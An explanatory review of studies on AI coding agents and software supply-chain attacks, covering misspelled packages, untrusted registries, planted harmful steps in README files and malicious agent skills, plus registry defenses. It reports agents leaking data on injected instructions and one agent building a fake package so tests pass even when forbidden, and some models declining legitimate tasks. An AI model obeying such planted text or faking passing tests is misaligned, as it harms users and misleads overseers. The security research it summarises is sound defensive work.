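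An agent counted as catching an attack if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything bad. The scoring relied mainly on the state of the project's environment at the end of the run and the commands the agent had issued, not on the agent's own account. This was a good choice because setup agents' claims of success are unreliable. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) gave agents projects that needed a private package they could not obtain. In one set of 16 runs, the agent built a fake replacement that made the project's tests pass every time. It still did so in 15 of 24 runs when its prompt explicitly forbade this.

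As a control, Bagmar and Saraf also tested the agents on a few clean projects. Every agent installed the right packages and raised no false alarms, so the agents were not objecting to everything. But there were too few clean projects to estimate a useful false-alarm rate.

### What the agents caught

Adding up the nine pairings gives these totals:

| Class | Problem in the project | Caught | Pairings that caught it every time |
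|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 | 7 of 9 |
| Name | Plausible spelling variant | 217 of 270 | 3 of 9 |
| Name | Misspelling in the manifest | 270 of 270 | 9 of 9 |
| Name | Misspelling with a reassuring pretext | 234 of 270 | 6 of 9 |
| Name | README and manifest disagree | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |
| Name | Hundreds of misspellings at once | 44 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Source | Dependency confusion | 55 of 90 | 5 of 9 |
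| Source | Untrusted local registry | 17 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Source | Untrusted external registry | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Source | Extra registry named only in a dependency file | 25 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Version | Known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 9 |
| Configuration | Settings that redirect the package manager | 30 of 90 | 2 of 9 |
| Output | Error message recommending a package | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |

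Agents fell for an obvious misspelling only twice, both times with the same package. They did worse on plausible variants, most of which differ from the real name only in punctuation. Overall, they caught these variants in 80% of runs, but only two of the nine pairings scored close to 80%. Cursor missed them in 28 of its 30 runs, accounting for more than half of the 53 misses. Without Cursor, the rate rises to 90% (215 of 240). Cursor's result is also hard to attribute to any particular model, since its automatic setting may have used several.

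More expensive models weren't reliably better at catching the variants. In Claude Code, Haiku caught 23 of 30 and the larger Sonnet caught 19, while GPT-5.4-mini, the cheapest of the Codex models, caught all 30. The misses were spread across all ten variant names, with each name installed by at least one pairing and missed in 2 to 12 of 27 runs.

Agents did surprisingly poorly on the project with 377 misspelled names in its dependency list, catching the problem in only 44 of 90 runs. Three pairings caught it every time, and another three never did. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the perfect score on manifest misspellings to agents having to read a name to install it from a manifest. This can't be true in general, because an agent can pass a whole dependency file to the package manager without reading each line. The perfect score may owe more to the test projects, which were small and had one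 bad name each. Real npm projects declare about thirty packages on average, by Arafat's count.

The names in the four smaller name scenarios were also unregistered. A run counted as a failure if the agent tried to install the wrong name, which is fair because a registered package could have run code at that point. But an agent that looked up the name first would have found no package, whereas it would have found one if an attacker had registered the name. The results may therefore overstate how safe agents are when they check the registry before installing, though it isn't clear how many did.

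Agents do install packages under newly claimed names outside the laboratory. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who registered some unclaimed names and traced installs on corporate machines to agents, including Claude and Codex. Eriksen's case of the copied skill files lacked this kind of evidence.

After the jqwik affair, the perfect score on error messages is only limited reassurance that agents distrust instructions in program output, because the scenario was easy. The project already contained the module reported as missing, and neither the README nor the manifest mentioned the recommended package. In Codex, the import often worked and the message never appeared, so some of the 90 "catches" involved no decision. An agent might well follow a more plausible message about a package that the project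 really lacked.

### Whether agents miss bad sources "almost everywhere"

According to Bagmar and Saraf, agents miss source attacks almost everywhere. That is hard to square with their own result for dependency confusion, which agents caught in 55 of 90 runs. The four source scenarios look like this for each pairing, with ten runs per cell:

| Harness and model | Dependency confusion | Local registry | External registry | Registry in dependency file |
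|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-codex | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

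Codex and Cursor missed source attacks "almost everywhere", catching 17 of 160. The five pairings that ran Claude models caught 110 of 200. Among these, Opus in Claude Code caught all 40 of its source attacks, as well as every other attack in the study except the vulnerable versions. So in mid-2026, one widely available agent consistently noticed bad sources on these projects.

The Claude models caught the dependency confusion attack in all 50 runs, while the other models caught it in 5 of 40. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this difference to the harness family in one place and to the model family in another. Their design can't separate the two, because they never ran a Claude model in Codex or a GPT model in Claude Code or Copilot.

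Some of these catches may also have been accidental. Bagmar and Saraf report that agents that avoided the bad package by splitting the installation into separate commands did so to prevent version conflicts, not because they suspected the registry, and that the same model followed the README word for word in other runs. This explanation fits the scattered successes in Codex and Cursor, but not a model that succeeded all ten times. The Claude models may have noticed the attack, or they may habitually install packages in a way that happens to avoid it. Such a habit would protect the user from this attack but give little reason to expect protection from the next one.

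The scoring rules don't show whether all 55 catches of dependency confusion were deliberate. For the configuration attack, Bagmar and Saraf gave Sonnet in Copilot no credit for runs where it avoided the bad package only because it wrongly assumed that the registry was offline. If they scored dependency confusion the same way, all 55 catches should be deliberate. But their general definition counts an agent that "avoided" the attack, which would include avoiding it by accident.

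Results for the untrusted registries depend a lot on what the agent considers normal. Developers often run a registry on their own machine for testing, and Bagmar and Saraf leave the local registry out of one of their later experiments because an agent could reasonably treat it as a development mirror. The local registry result, 17 catches in 90 runs, is therefore a harsh measure of agents' judgment. The external registry is a fairer test, and agents caught it in 30 of 90 runs. All of the improvement came from Copilot, which caught the local registry in 1 of 20 runs and the external one in all 20. Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.3-codex each caught the local registry three times and never caught the external one.

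Opus often recognized that the local registry was malicious by inspecting the package. It downloaded and unpacked the package without installing it, and found code that searched for secrets. This code was easy to read, unlike PromptMink's compiled malware. An agent that refused to use an unfamiliar registry because of its location would not need to read the code.

An agent that refused every unfamiliar registry would be very annoying to use. Bagmar and Saraf estimate that over 5,500 README files on GitHub tell users to add an extra registry, and PyTorch's own registry address appears in more than 10,000 Python dependency files. They suspect that models treat extra registries as routine because they are so common, whereas security advisories often warn about misspelled names. An agent could score perfectly on all four source attacks by rejecting every unfamiliar registry, so a test of its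 judgment would also need clean projects that use a legitimate private registry.

### One model in two harnesses

The best evidence about the harness comes from running the same model on identical copies of a project. Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local registry in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. (The 1 of 10 in the table above is a separate sample.) Together the two harnesses caught the attack 19 times in 40 runs. If the harness made no difference, the chance that all ten Claude Code runs would be among those 19 is

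$$p = \frac{\binom{30}{9}}{\binom{40}{19}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

The harness almost certainly mattered for this project, but Claude Code wasn't safer in every test. Sonnet 4.6 caught the external registry in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot. It caught the configuration attack in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 0 of 10 in Copilot. Sonnet also did better in Copilot on the two harder kinds of misspelling, which it caught in 55 of 60 runs, against 37 in Claude Code. The difference on misspellings seems to arise because Copilot rewrote a manifest before installing, while Claude Code ran the README's command.

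Bagmar and Saraf think Opus succeeded in Claude Code because the approval prompt serves as a checkpoint, giving the model a moment to act on its doubts. But they ran every harness non-interactively, with nobody there to approve or refuse anything. It isn't clear what the checkpoint would have been in those runs, or why it would help Opus with the external registry but not Sonnet.

They attribute Copilot's success with the external registry to security guidance in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness gives the model. This is more plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the guidance. Swapping one harness for another changes the prompt, the tools and the way files are presented all at once, so the experiment shows that the harness matters but not which part of it does.

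In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) compared harnesses that differed only in whether they asked for approval before each command. A script granted every request. Agents opened a signature or some other evidence of the software's origin before installing in 3 of 960 trials with approval requests and 6 of 960 without. The approval requests evidently didn't make the models more careful, although a modest effect would have been undetectable with rates this close to zero.

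By contrast, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* that switching on automatic approval raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6% for one model, GLM-5.2, run in six harnesses. The two results are compatible if approval works mainly by stopping commands that nobody approves, because an approval step would then add little protection when a script approves every command.

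The harness also affected safety in tests with other kinds of attack. In *HarnessSafe* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 for safety in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex. In *SkillHarm* (2026), attacks through malicious skills succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 in another harness, OpenCode, than in Codex, so OpenAI's models weren't always safest in OpenAI's own harness. The model mattered too, since Claude Opus 4.7 resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.4 did in OpenCode.

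### Warnings that arrive after the install

Agents often noticed a problem only after installing the package, and then told the user. Bagmar and Saraf call this install-then-flag and count it as a failure. It accounts for 68 of the 91 failed runs in the four smaller name scenarios.

If a malicious package runs code during installation, it may have stolen the developer's credentials before the agent writes such a warning. If the package manager blocks install scripts, a warning after installation but before the first import would still be in time. The agents in these tests had to import the project's main module to finish the job, so there would have been little time for a warning.

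An agent that flags a malicious package only after installing it has failed to prevent the attack, but flagging it is still much better than saying nothing. A developer who knows the package ran can limit the damage by revoking the stolen credentials. If the agent just reports a successful setup, the developer has no reason to revoke them.

A late warning about a package with a known vulnerability is nearly as good as an early one, because installing the package does no harm by itself and the developer usually has plenty of time to update it before releasing anything.

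Each test project specified an exact package version with a published vulnerability, and every agent installed it. The result, 0 catches in 270 runs, is the most lopsided in the study, but it is less alarming than it looks. Installing the specified version is arguably what the user wanted, and replacing it without asking could break the project. The real problem seems to be that most agents gave no warning. Opus named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot, but none of the runs with the other seven pairings mentioned it. The models do have some of the relevant knowledge, as Bagmar and Saraf found that the right prompt could bring it out.

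The true refusal rate is above zero. In a separate experiment, Sonnet refused to install another vulnerable version in 2 of 10 runs before the researchers added any advice about versions.

Bagmar and Saraf also say this result explains why Singla and colleagues found that agents introduce vulnerable versions more often than people do. This doesn't really follow, because the two studies looked at different tasks, and an agent could be bad at one and good at the other. The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests installed a version that somebody else had already chosen, whereas Singla and colleagues counted versions that agents added or updated themselves.

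### The same attacks on npm and Cargo

To check whether the problem is specific to Python, Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the attacks on npm and on Cargo, the package manager for Rust. They used Opus and Sonnet in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. On npm, Opus caught a misspelled name in every run, while Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed the package without comment. On Cargo, none of the three installed the misspelled package, but Sonnet and GPT-5.5 avoided it only because the name was unregistered and the build failed. They would presumably have installed it if the name had been registered.

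Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed packages from untrusted registries on both npm and Cargo. Opus refused an external npm registry, but it installed from a local one and warned the user afterward. It did the same in the Cargo test. Opus, the best agent in the study, did worse on npm and Cargo than on Python, where it caught the local registry in all ten of its Claude Code runs. This contradicts Bagmar and Saraf's statement that the result "mirrors Python exactly".

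The wording of the request may explain the difference. For npm and Cargo, the researchers told the agents to set up the project "following the README", but for Python they told the agents to read the project files. An agent told to follow the README has less reason to question it. However, nobody has tested the same agent on the same project with both requests, so the wording may have had no effect.

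In another experiment, Opus and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 package versions with known vulnerabilities through each of the three package managers. Python's and Rust's package managers printed no security warnings, and neither model mentioned any vulnerabilities in those installs. npm checks for known vulnerabilities after installing and prints a notice, which Opus passed on to the user all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once.

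Bagmar and Saraf conclude that the models don't mention a vulnerability unless the package manager reports one. The evidence from npm is good, particularly GPT-5.5's repeated omission of a warning that was already on the screen. But the conclusion doesn't fit Opus on Python. In the main study, Opus named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 Claude Code runs without a warning from the package manager, while here it named the vulnerability in none of 20 runs.

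One possible explanation is that the main study used vulnerabilities published between 2020 and 2024, while the 20 versions came from a set of advisories that the researchers describe only as "curated 2026". If those vulnerabilities were new in 2026, the models may never have learned about them. In that case, a model's memory would help least with the newest flaws, and only a lookup in a current database would catch them.

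### How far the results carry

Bagmar and Saraf compared agents only with other agents, not with people doing the same setup jobs, so there is no way to tell whether agents are more or less careful than developers. They suggest that agents reverse the usual pattern of risk, because misspelled package names have historically worked well as an attack on people but work badly on agents. However, Tschacher's study measured people who typed a wrong name themselves, whereas here the wrong name was already in the project's files. A developer who copied a command from a README would copy the misspelling too.

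Most scenarios also rest on a single project. For an agent that catches an attack in all $n$ of its runs, the 95% confidence interval that the researchers use has a lower limit of

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

With ten runs, a perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 72%, so the agent could still miss the attack one time in four. That estimate applies only to repeat runs of the same project. Of the 72 combinations of pairing and single-project scenario, 56 gave the same result in all ten runs, so running those projects again would add little. Testing more projects would be much more informative, because a registry with a more official-looking address or a package with less obvious malware could easily change the results.

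Agents' behavior also depends on the task. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted malicious scripts in 20 real projects and gave Codex four kinds of task. The attack succeeded in 24.9% of runs when the task was to set up the project, 45.5% when it was to run the tests, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. These attacks didn't involve registries, but the differences are a good reason not to treat one setup request as representative of all of a coding agent's work. Adding security rules made the agent give more warnings without clearly reducing the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came too late, as it does when an agent installs a package and only then flags it.

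The models tested are also no longer the latest, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the twelve scenarios on the models of late 2026. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code already caught everything except vulnerable versions, so its successors have little room to improve on these tests, but it is unclear whether weaker models and other harnesses now do as well. Two newer studies cover parts of the problem.

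In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) studied which package versions agents choose on their own. They gave 60 programming tasks that mentioned no packages to Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode. Opus declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs, and DeepSeek in 54 of 139. For each model, 30 of the outdated runs involved GitHub Actions (reusable steps for automated builds), where both models always wrote an old version from memory. Without those runs, the rates fall to 12 of 116 for Opus and 24 of 109 for DeepSeek.

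Neither model declared an outdated version on npm or PyPI. The agents usually added packages there with commands that fetch the latest release, or allowed any sufficiently new version. This supports the guess that agents pick old versions when they rely on memory, and do so much less often when the tool looks up the version for them. It is weak evidence about the 0 of 270, because an outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable and no project file told these agents which version to use. The agents also chose some outdated versions deliberately, to suit an older version of the programming language.

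Shan's study is the nearest thing to a follow-up, though it included no malicious packages. It tested whether agents asked to install one of six research projects would look at evidence of where the software came from, such as signatures and provenance records. In 1,920 trials with three models, agents opened any such evidence before installing only 9 times, and they never ran a command to verify it. All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5, which opened evidence in only 2.5% of its 360 trials. Most of the other trials used a small open model that typically finished in two steps and hardly explored the project, so the pooled rate of 0.5% understates Sonnet 5's rate.

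Stronger models did no better in a smaller set of trials. Claude Fable 5 opened none of the evidence in 50 attempts, GPT-5.6 opened none in 72, and the open model Kimi K2.6 opened some in one of 72. The trials ran without internet access, and most installations failed because other packages were missing, but the agents had decided to install before they could know the installations would fail.

Opus 4.8 caught attacks when something in the project looked odd, such as a misspelled name or an implausibly high version number. The agents in Shan's study had little to make them suspicious, and they didn't check. Even in the copies signed by the wrong person, an agent could have found this out only by verifying the signature. A more capable model may be better at noticing oddities, but a hijacked release of a legitimate package may not show any before installation.

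## Controlled tests of agents following instructions in documentation

An agent that installs only good packages can still do harm by following a harmful step in the documentation. Researchers have tested this by adding such steps to ordinary documents and counting how often agents carry them out. The rates range from zero to about 90%. Much of the variation comes from the age of the model, what the researchers counted as success, and whether the step looked like part of the agent's job.

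### Harmful steps in README files

The highest rates come from *You Told Me to Do It*, which Kao and colleagues published in March 2026. They collected 500 README files from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, 100 each for Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript, and added a harmful step to a copy of each. They tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7 with access to a terminal, files and the network. Most experiments averaged results over three random samples of 200 files.

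An attack counted as successful only if private data reached an outside server run by the researchers. Sending the wrong file or a placeholder counted as a failure. The success rate by this measure was up to 85%, although Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives a higher figure, about 91%, for one version that used a linked document. It gives about 84% for steps worded as direct commands.

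The programming language and the step's position in the file made little difference. Wording mattered more, because the agent sometimes treated a suggestion as optional and skipped it. The agent was also much more cautious about emailing data than about equivalent file transfers. Kao and colleagues think it had learned to associate risk with communication but not with file operations that expose the same data.

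The comparison of different actions used only seven trials per condition. Most file operations succeeded in six of seven trials when the step was in the README itself, which is consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 97%. The difference between email and file transfers is large enough to take seriously, but many of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

To compare models, the researchers built a simulated agent and gave it 150 of the files. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a function that would have leaked data, whether or not any data could leave the machine. Success rates ranged from 46% to 79% across Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small open OpenAI model. These rates measure attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 85%.

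Kao and colleagues also tested four complete agents and report a 100% rate of attempted execution. This presumably means that each agent attempted a harmful step at least once, since one of the four, the Claude agent, sometimes refused. Only the Claude agent sent data out. OpenDevin, an open-source agent now called OpenHands, issued the right command, but its sandbox blocked the connection.

The researchers call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". It seems more natural to call it security, because the sandbox protected the user's data even though the model failed to recognize the attack, and would have done so no matter how convincing the README was.

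### What reviewers and detectors noticed

Fifteen people from a European university, mostly with technical backgrounds, each reviewed three of the altered README files. None identified the harmful step in any of the 45 reviews. They reported nothing abnormal in 53.3% of the reviews and mentioned only grammar or awkward wording in 40%. In the remaining 6.6% (three reviews), they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

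The researchers asked participants to find sentences that needed clarification, revision or removal. They deliberately didn't mention security, because a warning would have made people unusually suspicious. The study therefore measured what people notice while editing a document, not while following it. A developer who had to upload a private file by hand might well stop and wonder why. The result is good evidence that a casual review won't catch a harmful step, but weak evidence that people would carry one out as often as the agent did.

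Kao and colleagues also tested 12 rule-based scanners and six language models. They asked each model whether a README was safe, with a simple yes-or-no prompt. Eight of the scanners caught nothing. The other detectors flagged these shares of files as unsafe:

| Detector | Clean README | Harmful step in README | Harmful step in linked document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
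| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Scanner for personal details | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Scanner for code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scanner for banned words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Scanner for prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The researchers conclude that neither approach works reliably without too many false alarms. This is fair for the scanners, though some of them were bound to fail because the list of banned words included "test" and "hello", and a scanner that flags code will flag almost any installation guide.

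The conclusion is too pessimistic about the better models. GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the steps in the README and raised no false alarms. They did much worse on linked documents, but a detector given only the README can't check the pages it links to. Checking each document when the agent reads it might work better. All the figures are multiples of 10%, which suggests that the test used about ten files of each type. With so few files, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of about 25% could still raise no false alarms.

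GPT-4o was also one of the models that often tried to leak data in the simulation. It seems to have been much better at recognizing a harmful step when asked about safety than when setting up a project. Similarly, Bagmar and Saraf's agents could recognize vulnerable versions if the prompt raised the subject.

### Harmful examples in agent skills

An attacker can also avoid giving the agent an explicit order. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) put harmful actions into material that agents reuse when they write code. They used a language model to expand 81 handmade examples into 1,070 malicious skills, then gave each agent a routine request that involved the skill. They assumed the agent had already loaded the skill, so the test didn't cover how it would find or choose one.

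The study reports two rates for each pairing of harness and model. If $G$ is the number of runs where the agent wrote harmful code without running it, $E$ the number where it ran the code, and $N$ the total of 1,070, then

$$\text{bypass rate} = \frac{G + E}{N}, \qquad \text{execution rate} = \frac{E}{N}$$

| Harness and model | Bypass rate | Execution rate | Technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
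| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The abstract compares bypass rates of 11.6% to 33.5% for disguised attacks with a 0% execution rate for explicit malicious instructions, which comes only from Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. The matching execution rate for disguised attacks is 2.3% (25 of 1,070 runs), so disguising the attack helped, but by far less than the abstract suggests. The bypass rate still matters because a developer may later run harmful code that the agent wrote but did not run.

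The 11.6% bypass rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 is also misleadingly low, because Qu and colleagues counted all runs in the total, including the 61% that ended in technical errors. Without those runs, the rate would be about 30%. For MiniMax in OpenHands, it would be about 76%, though the runs that finished may not be typical of the rest.

The harness made a large difference here too. GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code in 2.4% of runs in Claude Code and 27.1% in OpenHands, and Sonnet ran it 25 times in Claude Code and 115 times in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues argue that the harness hardly matters for a well-trained model like Sonnet, because only five attacks that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But most of the increase must therefore have come from attacks where Sonnet had written the harmful code in Claude Code without running it, so Claude Code, or the way Sonnet behaved in it,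 was preventing a lot of harm that refusals alone don't measure.

Only one of the 1,070 attacks ran with all three models in Claude Code. It changed the Python package manager's settings to add an untrusted registry, and the models treated this as routine configuration. Bagmar and Saraf's agents also often missed this kind of problem.

### Following instructions is the job

Following the README is part of setting up a project, so an agent has to judge each step rather than avoid these attacks by refusing every instruction.

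An agent's judgment seems to depend on its task. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu and colleagues found that agents warned the user in 30.9% of runs when setting up a project, but only 8.2% when running its tests. Among runs where the agent had read the harmful file, the attack succeeded in 26.4% of setup runs and 51.3% of test runs, so the difference wasn't due to agents failing to open the file.

Zhu and colleagues think agents treat setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to run. That is plausible, but the harmful code was in different files for the two tasks, so the type of file may matter as well as the task. Very short requests also lowered the attack's success rate, from 24.2% to 19.4%. In the case they examined closely, the agent never reached the harmful code because it ran fewer tests, not because it was more suspicious.

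Kao and colleagues recommend treating documentation as partly trusted and checking more sensitive actions more closely. For example, an agent could follow ordinary build steps but ask before sending local files anywhere. Evidence is mixed on whether telling a model to be careful helps. After Qu and colleagues reported their results, the OpenHands team added a warning that repository content is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had previously worked. However, three attacks is a very small sample, and security rules did not clearly help in the much larger study by Zhu and colleagues.

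Caution can also prevent the agent from finishing legitimate work. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised less often, in 8.4% of runs, but its success rate on the user's task fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one. Some of that drop may come from confusion rather than caution.

### Tests on newer models

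The 85% result came from a model that was already old when the study came out, and results from late 2026 are more encouraging. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, collected 43 real attacks from GitHub issues and pull requests and replayed them against five recent models. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and faster model, complied with eight of the attacks (19%).

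Some of this resistance came from Opus returning no answer, which it did in 22 of the 43 runs, so it didn't do the legitimate task either. It still returned no answer in six runs after the researchers removed the attackers' hidden text. Sonnet pointed out the attack in 24 runs, and in many of these it also completed the task.

These attacks were probably easier to recognize than the steps that Kao and colleagues wrote. Many asked an agent to reveal secrets when its task was to label bug reports, whereas a file transfer in an installation guide looks much more like part of the task. Nakibly and Babo also recorded only one response per attack and used simulated tools. Nobody seems to have repeated the README experiment on these models, so the drop from 85% to zero can't be attributed to better models alone.

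Newer models are still vulnerable to some attacks. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious code in repositories still got past commercial agents, though it didn't test documentation and kept only repositories where an attack had already worked.

### From repositories to package pages

Most of these tests used a cloned repository, whereas a registry shows a package's README on a web page. The text may be identical, and an agent that opens the page receives it in much the same way as any other document. There is no obvious reason why a model that follows a harmful step in one place would always reject it in the other. But the risk also depends on whether the agent reads the page at all, and whether anything stops it afterward:

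$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{completion} \mid \text{attempt})$$

The README experiment mostly measured the last two factors together, and the simulation measured only the middle one. In a cloned project, the first factor is high because setup begins with the README. But a package manager can install a registry package without the agent opening its page, and the agent is even less likely to read the pages of the dozens of indirect dependencies that come with it. The 85% figure is therefore not an estimate of the risk per package installed.

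The middle factor may differ too. The user has chosen the project and asked the agent to set it up, so the agent has some reason to follow the project's README. A dependency's README describes only one component, so the agent has less reason to accept a step in it that affects the rest of the machine. The agent might be more suspicious of such a step, or might follow it anyway because it came up during installation.

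An attacker also has less need to put instructions in documentation if the agent will install the package, since the package's code can steal files directly. As with TrapDoor's planted files, it would then be hard to tell whether the agent had contributed to the theft. Harmful instructions would matter more if the agent read the page without installing the package, or if a scanner would have caught malicious code. The command in jqwik's test output needed no malicious code, but it reached agents through a log rather than a package page.

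Qu and colleagues' results apply more directly to packages that include skills, such as those in TanStack's directory, because agents treat these skills as guidance, much as they did in the experiment. The study still does not account for the chance that an agent loads a particular skill, which is probably low if hundreds are available and only a few suit the task.

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing an attack through a registry by using instruction files to steer agents toward a package of the attacker's choice. But the planted text was in a file that the user had downloaded, and the registry only supplied the package. There seems to be no published test of harmful instructions on a registry page or in a package's metadata.

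Attacks hidden in GitHub READMEs appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo found them in four of the two million most-starred repositories and in none of 250,000 new ones. The four contained only two distinct attacks, because each also appeared in a renamed copy. The survey counted only text that GitHub hides from human readers, so it would have missed harmful steps written in plain view, like those in the README experiment. Registries can also display a README differently from GitHub, so someone checking the package page may not see the same text as someone checking the repository.

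The biggest unknown is how often agents read package pages. Researchers could measure this without staging an attack by checking the session logs of ordinary installations.

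## Registry-side defenses and how they performed

In the tests described in the last two sections, the user's safety depended largely on the agent noticing something wrong. A registry can block a malicious package before any agent sees it, and that one decision protects all of the registry's users. Most registry defenses also work equally well for people and agents, because they act on the publisher or the package and don't rely on the person or agent installing it to read carefully.

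npm and PyPI have added many defenses since 2024. Most of them protect legitimate packages from outsiders who steal a password or a token. They do less about new malicious packages, and almost nothing about text written for agents.

### Logins and tokens

Two-factor login requires a publisher to give a second proof of identity as well as a password. PyPI has required it for publishing since the beginning of 2024, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the LiteLLM attack described below. Attackers can still steal a six-digit code with a fake login page, but a hardware key works only with the real site. At the end of 2025, PyPI reported that just over 52% of active users had a method that resists phishing.

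Attackers can also get around a strong login by changing an account's email address or using a recovery code. Since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after either event, according to GitHub's (2026) overview of npm's defenses. This gives the real owner time to notice and object.

None of this helps much if an attacker has a publishing token. Automated builds publish packages with nobody present to touch a hardware key, so registries have long issued tokens that work without a login. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced shorter token lifetimes from October 2025 and scheduled the oldest kind of token to stop working in November. Shorter lifetimes help only if the token expires before the thief uses it. In the Cline case, the attacker published with a stolen token within 20 days of first attacking the project.

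### How trusted publishing works

Trusted publishing removes the stored token altogether. PyPI introduced it in 2023 and npm made it generally available in July 2025. On npm, it works like this:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which source repository may publish the package, and which workflow file (a script for automated builds) it must use.
2. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed identity token naming the repository and the workflow.
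3. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's settings. If they match, it issues a credential that expires within minutes.
4. The workflow uses this credential to publish the release.

By the end of 2025, over 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing. They made up about 7% of all projects but produced more than 20% of the year's uploaded files, presumably because many other projects are inactive.

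Trusted publishing protects very well against a leaked token that an attacker obtains weeks later. It is much weaker against someone who controls the build, because the registry issues a credential to any run that matches the settings. The Ultralytics attacker exploited this in 2024, and others have since done the same on npm.

### Valid provenance on malicious releases

npm automatically attaches provenance to releases that use trusted publishing, unless the publisher opts out. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) tells maintainers that users can then verify "where and how your package was built". This is accurate, but it doesn't tell users whether the code is safe.

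In 2026, several attackers published malware with valid provenance. On June 1, more than 30 packages from Red Hat's cloud services carried the Miasma worm. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker used a compromised maintainer account to add a false release workflow to temporary branches of the source repositories. npm accepted the resulting releases, which had valid provenance. The project had protected its main branch, but this did not prevent the attack because the attacker did not need to change that branch.

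In August, an attacker published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for web applications. All ten had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September case in which another compromised npm package had valid provenance.

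Provenance still helps narrow down where an attack happened, as it did for Ultralytics. A missing record can also be a warning, as in the Nx attack, but only if the package normally has one. Only 17% of PyPI uploads in 2025 had an attestation (PyPI's term for a signed statement such as a provenance record), so for most packages a missing attestation is not a warning sign.

Provenance also helps only if someone checks it, and the agents in Shan's study almost never did. PyPI plans to display security signals more clearly on its website, which should help people who visit a package's page, but an agent that installs from the command line may never open that page. Automatic provenance checks in the package manager would help agents much more, though these checks would still have passed the malicious releases above.

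### The trusted publishing flaw

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker use npm's trusted publishing without compromising the maintainer or the build. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) gives Bloom's account and GitHub's response.

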